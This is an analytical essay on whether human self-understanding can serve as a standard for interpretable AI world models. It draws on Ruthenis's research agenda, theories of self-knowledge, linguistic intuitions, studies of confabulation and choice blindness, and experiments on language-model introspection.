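# Human Self-Understanding as a Standard for Interpretable AI World Models

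## The proposed standard and the argument behind it

People and AI systems predict and plan using a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. AI safety researchers want to read AI systems' world models to learn what a system takes to be true before anyone relies on it, but they have not settled how well they need to understand them. In September 2025 Thane Ruthenis, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), suggested a threshold in a footnote to *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*. Ruthenis suggests that an AI's world model is interpretable enough if people understand it as well as they understand their own, and are rightly confident that they do.

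This human-level standard is appealing because people already rely on one another with no more self-understanding than it requires. Nobody can fully explain how they see, speak, judge or choose, yet patients act on a doctor's judgment and courts act on a witness's. But if people understand their own minds poorly, the standard may be low.

### World models

A person on a railway platform knows, without trying it, what would happen if they stepped in front of a moving train. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) gives this example and traces the idea of world models to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In 1943 Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there and pick the best one before acting.

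Early AI researchers built world models by hand. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU used a simple model of blocks on a table to answer questions like whether a pyramid can support a block. Hand-built models failed in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they can form an approximation of their surroundings during training without anyone coding the rules.

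Experiments can test whether a particular network has learned a world model. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan, but its performance dropped sharply when they blocked 1% of the streets at random. It could have routed around the closures if it had learned a consistent street map, but it had learned conflicting guesses about individual corners. By contrast, *General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that more capable systems must learn a predictive model of their environment. The result covers any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals while staying within a set margin of the best possible performance. The proof applies to any architecture or training method, and it provides algorithms for extracting the model from the agent's behaviour. The two findings are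 compatible because the Manhattan model, which failed when a few streets were closed, was not an agent of that general kind.

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, describe much debate over what a world model is, how to build one and how to evaluate it. Some writers use the term for a whole AI product, as in the Social Science Research Council's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, where world models are AI systems that predict how an environment will change in response to action. The human-level standard instead concerns the representation inside a mind or machine.

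### Interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what an AI system represents and how it computes its outputs. Someone may understand one without the other. For example, an engineer might find that a navigation network represents closed streets without knowing how it uses that information to compute a route.

Programmers write the instructions and name the variables in ordinary software, so a patient reader can recover both. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers. A training process adjusts them until the outputs are good, and nobody decides what any one number is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work backwards from the numbers to the functions the network has learned. Ruthenis complains that this work scales poorly, since a bigger network takes more human labour to decipher.

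Understanding also comes in degrees, so a network's owners could call it interpretable after decoding a hundredth of it. Anyone who wants to make interpretability a safety requirement has to say how much of the network must be understood.

### A world model without an agent

Ruthenis arrived at the standard while planning a more ambitious project. The agenda is the first of five posts in the sequence *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*. In it, Ruthenis is pessimistic about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and thinks too few competent people are working on it for artificial general intelligence, with too little time. Ruthenis proposes first building a powerful world model that belongs to no agent. It would describe the world and have no goals of its own.

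Ruthenis's earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, focused on the world model inside an agent, whereas the standalone version has no agent. Researchers who could read the agent's world model might find a concept of human values there and use it as the agent's target, though Ruthenis worried that people may be too confused for their "values" to be anything definite.

*Research Agenda* sets demanding requirements for the world model. It should hold or generate enough knowledge to get humanity past the danger from advanced AI, for example a method for enhancing adult intelligence or a complete science of neural networks. It should neither be part of a dangerous agent nor simulate one that could escape. People should be able to read it in symbolic form, with about as much effort as learning a huge codebase and a new physics textbook together, and to navigate from its general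 structure to the details they want. Ruthenis guesses that the work would take three to five years and is "cautiously optimistic" about the safety requirement.

### The argument from the human case

Ruthenis argues that a model of the whole world need not be too messy to read, and offers the human world model as what the agenda calls an existence proof. A human world model appears to be "autosymbolic", meaning that the mind that contains it can parse it as a structure of symbols. A person can think about cats, interest rates or the liver, and combine these ideas at will. This is puzzling because reasoning depends on working memory, which can hold only a small amount at one moment.

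According to Ruthenis, people handle complex systems by chunking, which means grouping parts into larger units and treating each unit as a single thing. A biology student learns how cells work, then thinks of tissues in terms of cells and organs in terms of tissues, without ever having to picture every cell in the body. People can also reason from larger units to smaller ones. To predict how a geopolitical event will affect an acquaintance at a certain company, one can estimate the event's effect on the economy, then the effect of that change on the company, and ignore all other companies.

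From the success of this method Ruthenis infers something about the world. If people can understand so much in steps that each fit into working memory, then the world must allow such steps. Ruthenis calls them "locally simple": each is simple given the ones before it. The Natural Abstractions agenda, a research programme to which John Wentworth and David Lorell contribute, tries to express this mathematically. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the low-level parts of a system and Λ for its high-level state. The parts are then independent of one another given that state:

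P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

The high-level state is the information that all the parts carry redundantly. For example, several thermometers in one room give similar readings because they measure the same temperature, and any one of them is enough to estimate it. If their errors are unrelated, someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing about one thermometer by reading another.

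If the world has this structure, builders of a readable model need a way to extract it, not a theory of what people find readable. Ruthenis proposes compression. The shortest description that loses nothing would record each shared fact only once, at the level where it applies, and so should have the layered form that people use. To keep the result legible, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language that people already read, such as Python. A compressor that did better in an unfamiliar language would first have to define that language in Python as briefly as possible. It could not hide a neural network in the definition without adding every one of the network's parameters to the length. A reader could trace any unfamiliar term back to plain Python and work forward from there to understand it.

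Ruthenis offered small bounties for flaws, and commenters found several weak points. One pointed out that simple parts do not guarantee a simple whole, because even a tiny Turing machine (an idealised computer) can behave in extremely complicated ways. Chunking therefore works only where the interactions between the parts are manageable too. Ruthenis's examples are biology, economics and code, all subjects in which chunking has had some success. People can think of fewer examples of things they never managed to understand, so the inference from human science to the structure of the universe rests on a favourable sample.

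A commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* objected to the compression step. The commenter argued that if the basic laws of physics are very simple, those laws and the initial conditions generate all of history, so adding organs or economies to the description only makes it longer. The commenter allowed that constant random noise in the universe might change this. A real compressor, with limited data and computing power, could not simulate the universe from its beginning, so the objection weakens the project less than it weakens the claim that the shortest description must be layered.

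Another commenter doubted that a model could be both powerful and readable, citing a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that does the job, and Ruthenis replied that a model can be complex in this sense and still be well organized. Nobody could hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but people use it easily because they look up only the article they want. This answers the objection from the theorem, but it leaves open whether a superhuman model would divide into parts that a person could understand.

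Ruthenis also uses the human case to argue that the computation is feasible, since brains build world models with a reasonable amount of computation. Ruthenis adds that translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds a fixed overhead, however long the program, so making a world model readable should also add only a fixed overhead. But the underlying theorem is about the length of descriptions and doesn't limit the time it takes to find a short one. Ruthenis also grants that earlier attempts to learn in symbols failed, and attributes this to the difficulty of searching among symbolic structures. The new process could use any method, provided that its output was symbolic. Nobody has yet built such a process, so the human mind remains the only working example.

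### The footnote and its condition

Ruthenis concedes in the footnote that the example is imperfect. Parts of a person's world model may be accessible only through intuition, and nobody can break their own concepts down into basic functions or the activity of neurons. Ruthenis still considers human models "symbolic enough", and would count an AI's model as interpretable if people could understand it as well as they understand their own. Ruthenis adds in brackets that people must also be confident that they have understood it correctly.

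The condition in brackets is more demanding than the comparison itself. People generally feel that they understand their own minds, but they can be mistaken, and an account of a machine's world model could be just as satisfying and just as wrong. Confidence in the account is worth having only if the account is accurate, which someone has to establish by checking it against the model. The footnote offers no method for doing so. Without the condition, the standard would allow every kind of mistake that people make about themselves, so including it may already make the standard stricter than any that people meet in understanding their own minds.

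Ruthenis treats the human level as a fallback, and expects the finished model to be one that people could eventually understand in full. An exchange in the comments on *Research Agenda* shows how the fallback might be used. A reader suggested that the model need not be symbolic throughout. People can see at once that a large box will not fit inside a smaller one, for example, because they have a feel for physical space, without working through a proof about volumes. The reader thought a dense representation of that sort would be acceptable so long as some system could decode it for people and nobody suspected that the decoding was incomplete. Ruthenis agreed that this was the "symbolic enough" case and that it might do, though one could also ask for an explanation of the explanation, and repeat the request until only symbols were left.

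### Bicycles, painting and grammar

One commenter thought the premise that people can read their own world models was plainly false in most domains. If people could read off how they type or pick things up with one hand, the commenter argued, they should find it much easier than they do to do the same with the other. If they had symbolic access to their own vision, learning to paint would not take so long. Nearly everyone can produce grammatical sentences and hear when one is wrong, but most people have to be taught the rules. Psychologists have studied such everyday skills at length. The commenter allowed that abstract thinking might be an exception for some people, but said the right comparison was with competent, experienced people in each domain, since Ruthenis wanted a system that would outperform them.

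Ruthenis thought that this overlooked how much of their own world models people do understand. Every concept a person has, such as "cat", "tree" or "grammar", is a variable in their world model that they can retrieve, understand and use in reasoning. People do have to reverse-engineer their instincts, and they cannot reduce most concepts to basic mathematical operations, but the part they have interpreted is still vast. It contains everything people consciously know, including all of science and technology. Someone who understood a superhuman world model equally well would gain a great deal of new knowledge.

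The critic accepted that last point but disputed the appeal to science. Scientists work together, so they can build only on steps they can explain to one another, but the steps inside one scientist's head are often opaque. The critic's example was research taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing. The critic also expected a model with only human-level readability to lag well behind unreadable ones.

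Ruthenis and the critic can both be right about the facts. Ruthenis counts the concepts that people can call up and use, while the critic asks whether people can see the workings behind what they do. A native speaker has the concept of grammar but may be unable to explain which rule makes a sentence sound wrong. So the human mind shows only that a powerful world model can be partly readable to its owner, while the agenda needs one that is fully readable. The human case would support that stronger claim only if the readable part could function without the rest, and the example of research taste suggests that it often cannot.

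Another difference is that a person uses their concepts with the same brain that formed them, whereas an AI's world model would have to make sense to someone outside it. Understanding the model "as well as our own" might mean being able to think with its concepts, state its rules, or explain what led it to a particular prediction, and a person who can do one of these may be unable to do another. It is therefore unclear whether the standard is coherent, meaning that it specifies a definite level of understanding that someone could test for. If it is coherent, it may still not be adequate, because people who understood an AI's world model that well might not know enough to rely on it.

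## Five ways a person can understand what they know

A fluent English speaker who hears "Who do you think that saw Mary?" notices at once that something is wrong. Without "that", the question is fine. Speakers know the rule well enough to use it, but few could state it and fewer could explain it. The human-level standard could therefore refer to at least five abilities: using knowledge, stating it, tracing what caused a particular judgment, breaking the knowledge into parts, and checking and correcting it.

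### One sentence, five kinds of understanding

Nearly every native speaker can use this piece of knowledge. Early researchers thought that only speakers of some dialects rejected the sentence, but *Revisiting the COMP-trace effect* (Goodall, 2025) reports that careful experiments have since found that almost all speakers reject it.

A speaker has to compare several sentences to state this knowledge. "Who do you think Mary saw?" and "Who do you think that Mary saw?" are both acceptable, so "that" makes the question unacceptable only when it asks about the person who did the seeing. The linguist David Perlmutter first noted this pattern in 1968, though speakers were already following it without being able to state it.

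Tracing a judgment means finding what caused it on a particular occasion. Gross argues in *Linguistic Intuitions* that linguists can treat speakers' judgments as evidence without assuming that speakers know why they made them. One of Gross's examples is the sentence with several nested clauses, such as "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was old". Such a sentence may sound bad because it overloads memory, not because it breaks a rule of grammar. It may feel wrong to a listener in the same way as the question about Mary, so the feeling alone doesn't show which cause produced the judgment.

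Breaking the knowledge into parts means finding the simpler operations that produce it. Even experts disagree about what those operations are. On one analysis, "who" starts as the subject of "saw" and moves to the front of the question in steps, and "that" forces a first step shorter than the grammar permits. On a rival analysis, speakers plan a clause that begins with "that" as a separate unit, and they have difficulty when a unit opens with a gap where a word would normally be.

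In 2024 Goodall and Boyoung Kim found evidence for the planning analysis. Native speakers of Korean and Spanish, who probably plan less far ahead in English, disliked questions of this type even without "that". A year later Goodall favoured the grammatical analysis, partly because "Who did hire Mary?" sounds wrong unless the speaker stresses "did", even though its gap doesn't seem to start a planning unit. Goodall could hear the whole time that the sentences were bad, and only changed position on why.

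Checking and correcting a first impression is a separate ability. English speakers tend to accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" when they first hear it (Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues, *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion*, 2018), but on reflection they judge it incoherent. The words "than I have" give no number of people to compare with. A speaker can correct the first impression without knowing what produced it.

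### The standard as a table

Since a person can have one of these abilities without another, no single number captures how well people understand their own world model. Write h(d, k) for how well people understand their own model of domain d in kind k, where a domain might be grammar, arithmetic or other people's intentions. Write a(d, k) for how well people understand the AI's model of the same domain in the same kind. The standard then compares two tables, and the footnote leaves open how to compare them. A strict reading requires the AI's table to match or exceed the human one everywhere:

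a(d, k) ≥ h(d, k) for every d and k

A looser reading requires this only on average, with a weight w(d, k) for the importance of each cell:

Σ w(d, k) a(d, k) ≥ Σ w(d, k) h(d, k)

The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose people score 0.9 for using their knowledge of grammar and 0.2 for tracing their judgments, but 0.3 and 0.8 on the same measures for their understanding of the AI's model. With equal weights, both averages are 0.55, so the AI's model passes if the scores are averaged. It fails the strict reading because people can't use it as fluently as they use their knowledge of grammar.

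The average is a poor safety criterion because a good understanding of one area can hide a gap in another. Engineers who understood an AI's knowledge of chemistry very well could pass while knowing nothing about how it represents the intentions of the people around it. Averaging also requires a common scale and a set of weights, which Ruthenis doesn't supply, while the strict reading requires only a comparison within each cell.

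But the strict reading copies the gaps in human self-understanding, because it requires people to trace the AI's judgments only as well as they can trace their own. It also fails where people have no knowledge to compare. Ruthenis wants the model to contain science that nobody has yet discovered. For that science h is zero, so the inequality would hold even if people understood none of it. A defender could take a value for h from a neighbouring domain, for example by requiring people to understand the AI's new physics as well as physicists understand existing physics. That is reasonable, but it requires a decision that the original wording doesn't settle.

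The values of h also depend on whose understanding counts. For the question about Mary, three candidates compare roughly as follows.

| Kind of understanding | Ordinary speaker | Linguist | Linguistics as a field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using | Hears the fault at once | Hears the fault at once | Gathers judgments from many speakers |
| Stating | Can often say only that it sounds wrong | Can describe the pattern | Has had a description since 1968 |
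| Tracing | Rarely knows the cause | Can propose a cause | Can test rival causes on new sentences |
| Breaking into parts | Has no analysis | Can defend an analysis | Has many analyses and no consensus |
| Checking and correcting | Can reconsider a first impression | Can compare near-identical sentences | Can run controlled experiments |

Training changes some rows much more than others. Gross and Jennifer Culbertson compared people with no training in linguistics, practising syntacticians and people in between, and found that their judgments of sentences were highly consistent. The exception was a group with no formal exposure to any science of the mind, and the researchers suspected that this group had not understood the task. Experts are mainly better at explaining the judgments. If "our own" understanding means that of a whole field, the standard is higher in most rows, but perhaps no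 individual overseer has that understanding. The same choice arises for a(d, k), since a specialist team may understand an AI's model far better than the people who rely on it.

### Understanding from inside and from outside

People understand their own concepts partly by using them. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that someone who wants to know whether they believe there will be a third world war considers the world, not their own mind. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020) quotes him as saying that one uses "whatever procedure I have for answering the question whether p". Similarly, speakers find out whether a sentence is acceptable to them by trying it out.

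Nobody can do this directly with a world model outside their own head. This is the inside-outside problem. Even if an AI's world model had exactly the same structure as the engineer's own, the engineer would have to read the AI's model instead of running it.

Ruthenis suggests in the comments on *Research Agenda* that a person could operate the external model by choosing concepts from it, combining them and pressing "run". The operator would get the model's results, as someone who can't work out square roots gets them from a calculator, and could use the knowledge without being able to trace or correct it. Or people could study the model's concepts until they could think with them, as students do with physics. They would then be running a copy in their own heads, and would need evidence that it matched the original.

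### Three accounts of self-knowledge

How serious this problem is depends on how people know their own minds, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) reviews the main accounts. Three of them have different consequences for the standard.

David Armstrong, following a tradition that goes back to John Locke, thought that people have an inner sense, a "self-scanning process" that takes mental states as input and produces representations of them. He thought the scanner's connection to those states was an ordinary causal one, so he accepted that a scanner could in principle be connected to someone else's mind. If so, engineers might build an instrument that gave them the same sort of access to an AI's states, and the inside-outside problem would be only a technical obstacle. Even then, the instrument might not show how the AI's model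 arrived at the representations it detected.

Sydney Shoemaker objected that if people learned what they believe through an inner sense, a rational person could lack that sense, as some people lack sight, and so be blind to their own beliefs. He thought this was impossible. Amy Kind replied that even if rational people can always learn what they believe, they might do so through an inner sense.

An AI might also scan itself, but this would be hard to establish. Everything a language model does depends on its internal states, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* A model that labels a film review as positive uses these states without monitoring them. They count a system as monitoring itself in the strong sense only if one of its processes takes a representation of another of its computations as input.

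Peter Carruthers defends self-interpretation in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). His *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) summarises the theory, which holds that people learn their own beliefs and desires with the faculty they use to work out other people's. They have more evidence in their own case, because they can also observe their inner speech and mental images, but they still have to interpret that evidence. Krista Lawlor, who holds a related view, describes a woman who finds herself thinking "have another" beside her son's crib. To find out whether she wants another child, she has to work out whether the words express a real wish or a daydream.

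Carruthers relies partly on experiments in which students write essays against their own opinions, for example in favour of higher tuition fees. Students who think they chose freely to write the essay later report less opposition to the fees, while students who think they had little choice don't change their reports. The freely written essays are typically no more persuasive than the others. Carruthers argues that if students had direct access to their real opinion, they would notice that they were misreporting it and feel worse, but they feel better. A critic replied in a published comment that such results show that self-knowledge is fallible, but not that it is as unreliable as knowledge of other people.

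If Carruthers is right, the inside-outside problem is only a difference in the available evidence. People could understand an AI's model much as they understand themselves, by interpreting what it does. But human self-understanding would also be worse than it feels, so meeting the standard would provide less assurance than it seems to.

Alex Byrne developed Evans's observation into the transparency account, in a 2018 book and earlier papers. In Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), Byrne gives the method as an inference from a fact about the world to a fact about one's mind:

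p, therefore I believe that p

Inferring that you believe something from the claim itself looks like terrible reasoning. Peterson (2018), in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, objects that the height of the world's tallest person is no evidence that anyone in particular believes that person is that tall. Byrne replies that nobody can reason from a premise without believing it, so the conclusion is true even when the premise is baseless. For example, someone who trusts a fortune-teller's promise that they will meet a beautiful stranger can still know that they believe it. Nishi Shah and David Velleman raise a different objection, that considering whether something is true may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one.

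The method works only for one's own beliefs. Byrne notes that inferring "André believes that p" from "p" will often lead to mistakes, and so will inferring "the AI's model represents that p". An engineer who reasoned this way would attribute their own opinions to the AI, and would be wrong wherever its model contained information they lacked or an error they hadn't made. On this account, people can easily state their own beliefs without knowing what caused them, but they can't state an AI's beliefs as easily.

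The three accounts can be compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pluralist view in which people use different methods for different mental states. If so, h is high in some cells and low in others for unrelated reasons, and a single tool for reading AI systems is unlikely to reproduce the whole human table.

### Confidence and accuracy

Ruthenis adds that people must be confident that their understanding of the AI's model is accurate. People can't confirm their understanding of their own minds by introspection alone, meaning the access to their own minds that outsiders lack. Suppose a speaker thinks they rejected a sentence because it was too long, and their only evidence is that this explanation seems right to them. Introspecting again will probably give them the same impression, whether or not length was the cause.

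Carruthers argues that the mind even has built-in rules that hide such errors. One rule leads from "I think I am in this state" to "I am in this state", and another leads from "I think I am not in this state" to "I am not in this state". People who apply these rules to themselves will not see how they could be mistaken, so their certainty is poor evidence that they are right.

Byrne's inference is a partial exception, since people who use it to report a current belief are nearly always correct. However, it confirms only that they hold the belief now, not what caused it, how it breaks into parts or whether it is true.

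For the rest, people need an outside measure, and a good one can be hard to find. Alvin Goldman calls this "the problem of calibration". A brain scan can identify pain only because researchers have already matched scans with people's reports of pain, so the scan can't provide a wholly independent test of those reports. After the psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel studied introspective reports together in detail, Hurlburt remained optimistic about their reliability and Schwitzgebel remained sceptical.

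Researchers have an advantage with some AI systems because they can read certain internal quantities directly. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which sentence was better or whether each was acceptable. Both methods gave mostly correct answers but agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

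Song and colleagues then added an observer control, which compares a model with outsiders who try to predict the same facts. If a model had privileged access, meaning information about its own states that an equally informed outsider lacks, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model. They did not, even when the two models differed only in the random numbers that started their training. The models could use their knowledge of grammar and answer questions about it, but their answers showed no privileged access to their own workings. The probabilities give an outside measure of which sentence a model prefers, but not of why.

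Both tables, h for people's understanding of themselves and a for their understanding of the AI, have to record accuracy on comparable tests. If they recorded how well people feel they understand, they could match perfectly even if people's accounts of themselves and of the AI were both false. When the tables record accuracy, the condition on confidence becomes one of statistical calibration, meaning that how sure people are matches how often they are right.

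### A vague standard as a design guide

Ruthenis could reply that this criticism puts too much weight on a footnote. The human level is only a fallback, and a vague goal can still guide the work, just as an architect can design a comfortable house without defining comfort. Ruthenis's goal already excludes a model that people could read only after solving major philosophical problems. Ruthenis also imagines a "crank" that would control how faithful the model's explanations were. Engineers wouldn't have to set the required level in advance, because they could keep turning the crank as long as they had doubts.

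This is a good reply for design, and the table strengthens it. If people understand one prototype at least as well as another in every cell and better in some, builders can prefer it without knowing any value of h or agreeing on weights. This comparison doesn't help when one prototype is easier to state and another is easier to trace, or when somebody has to decide whether the finished model is safe to rely on. Builders also can't leave the accuracy condition vague until the end. If they chose between prototypes by how well readers felt they understood them, they would tend to select for persuasive explanations, so they need an outside test of understanding from the first prototype.

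## How accurately people explain their own choices

To test whether people know what caused their judgments, researchers must identify the causes without relying on those people's explanations. For choices, they can do this by changing one feature of a situation for some people but not others and measuring how much the choices differ. They then ask everyone what influenced them.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments of this kind and added several of their own. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and explain themselves by inferring a plausible cause. If so, the human-level standard would require very little tracing of an AI's judgments. More recent experiments suggest that people know a good deal about why they prefer one home or film to another. The two sets of results mostly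 concern different kinds of cause, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

In their best-known study, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but almost four times as many people chose the rightmost pair as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer". In a similar survey of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns, participants also favoured the right-hand end.

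Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 critical review that the shoppers may have been right. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. The shopper will end up with the rightmost pair by comparing quality, just as they say, and position will affect only the order in which they look. Nisbett and Wilson had also wondered whether people were following a habit of shopping around before committing themselves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that introspection is about the process of deciding, so critics are wrong to fault it for missing the causes of that process. These are fair defences of the shoppers' honesty and even of their introspection. But a shop owner relying on their advice would still want to know that rearranging the stockings would change it, and the shoppers could not have told them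 that.

The word-pair study is harder to explain this way. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs and then answer questions with whatever came to mind. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answer on average, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

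When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. But their answers did not match the real effects. For some pairs, no students reported an influence, and for others, many more reported one than were probably influenced.

Some of the students' explanations may still have been true. If 10% of people say "Tide" without a cue and 20% say it with one, about half of the cued students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway. For them, a mother's shopping habits may have been the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their cues may often have been only one of several causes, and not always the most important.

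They also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Maier asked people to tie the ends together in as many ways as they could. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. One who didn't, a professor of psychology, instead described a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees.

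Maier also gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. So even the people who correctly credited the real hint may have been picking the most plausible cause.

People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. More than half said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise.

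Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the results don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. But they admitted that they were no better at predicting what would affect the participants than the participants were at reporting what had. Most of the features they expected to matter had no effect.

### The observer control

A person might have access to their own mental processes but report them carelessly. Nisbett and Wilson tested for access with an observer control, as Song and colleagues later did with language models. They described the word-pair study to people who had not taken part and asked how likely each cue was to affect each answer. The outsiders' estimates were positively correlated with the participants' own reports, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the cues' real effects.

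Participants and observers were therefore inaccurate in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that both groups had relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people. Their view is close to Carruthers's later theory of self-interpretation, though Nisbett and Wilson thought people rarely consulted even the private evidence they had.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a more detailed version. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant was about to meet her. Participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she was, then said how much each of these five facts had influenced each judgment. Observers read only short descriptions of the facts,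 not the file, and predicted their influence. For each judgment, the researchers correlated the participants' average reports with the observers' average predictions and with the facts' real effects.

| Judgment | Reports and observers' predictions | Reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

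Participants were right about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent, so participants could be right without observing their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that researchers should credit people with awareness of an influence only when their reports are more accurate than those of observers.

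These data are a weak test of that rule, though it is a good one. On three of the judgments, both groups' correlations were close to zero. This shows that the participants had no useful information about those effects, but not what they would know about easier ones. On intelligence, both groups were nearly perfect, so participants had almost no room to do better than the other group. Each correlation is also based on only five averages.

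Averages can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and all of them report this correctly. The average effect and the average report are both zero, so neither shows that the participants knew how the coffee affected them. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that some of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-applicant study, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to the causes of their judgments. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report, and suggested that researchers ask under what conditions people have access to causes, instead of whether they have it at all. Ten years after the original paper, Peter White treated access and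 accuracy as separate questions. This separation is necessary because a report can be accurate without any access, as the intelligence judgments show.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Group comparisons cannot identify which person gave a false explanation. To identify one, researchers need a case where they know the stated reason could not have been the real one.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found such cases in the 1970s among split-brain patients. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of these patients' brains. Each half then sees mainly what is on the opposite side, and in most people only the left half can speak. Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a teenage patient, P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. When they asked him to pick related pictures from a set, he pointed to a chicken with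 his right hand and to a shovel, which goes with snow, with his left. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

P.S.'s explanation of the shovel was a confabulation, a sincere account of one's own behaviour that doesn't give the real cause. The half of his brain that could speak had not seen the snow, yet he gave a reason for choosing the shovel instead of saying he didn't know. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", a system that produces explanations for whatever the person does. The case shows that someone can fluently explain an action without any information about its cause. However, surgery had kept that information from reaching the speaking half of P.S.'s brain, so the case can't show how often people with intact brains lack it.

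Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, put healthy people in the same position. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked participants to explain their choice. On three trials, though, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card to give participants the photograph they had rejected.

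Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. Including the switches that people later claimed in an interview to have noticed raised the total to at most 26%. Making the faces less alike did not help. People did better with unlimited time than with two or five seconds, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces they noticed no more than 27% of switches at the time. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

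People who missed a switch usually explained why they preferred the face in their hand. Some explanations were false, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman gave her dark hair as a reason. Others still described the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. Raters who did not know which faces the experimenter had switched found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between explanations of real choices and of switched ones. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is normal and that we should require proof that an explanation is truthful. That goes beyond the evidence, which shows only that listeners can't tell true explanations from false ones by how they sound.

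*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented the choice blindness method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists often cited but no longer pursued. Other researchers took up the method, and *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes replications in a variety of domains. Replications also raised the question of whether some participants notice the manipulation but don't report it.

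Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants describe how they had made the choice. With this help, participants detected 80% of the switches. The researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right guidance. However, going over the choice may have simply fixed the chosen face in memory, so participants could have noticed the switch without knowing why they had picked that face.

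A more direct challenge came from Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They ran the experiment on a computer, tracked participants' pupil size, and afterwards explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the switched pairs. In the first of two experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They reported 56% of the switches at the time but identified 84% of them afterwards, and rarely picked out a pair that had not been switched. Their pupils widened, as pupils do when people are surprised, even after switches they had not reported.

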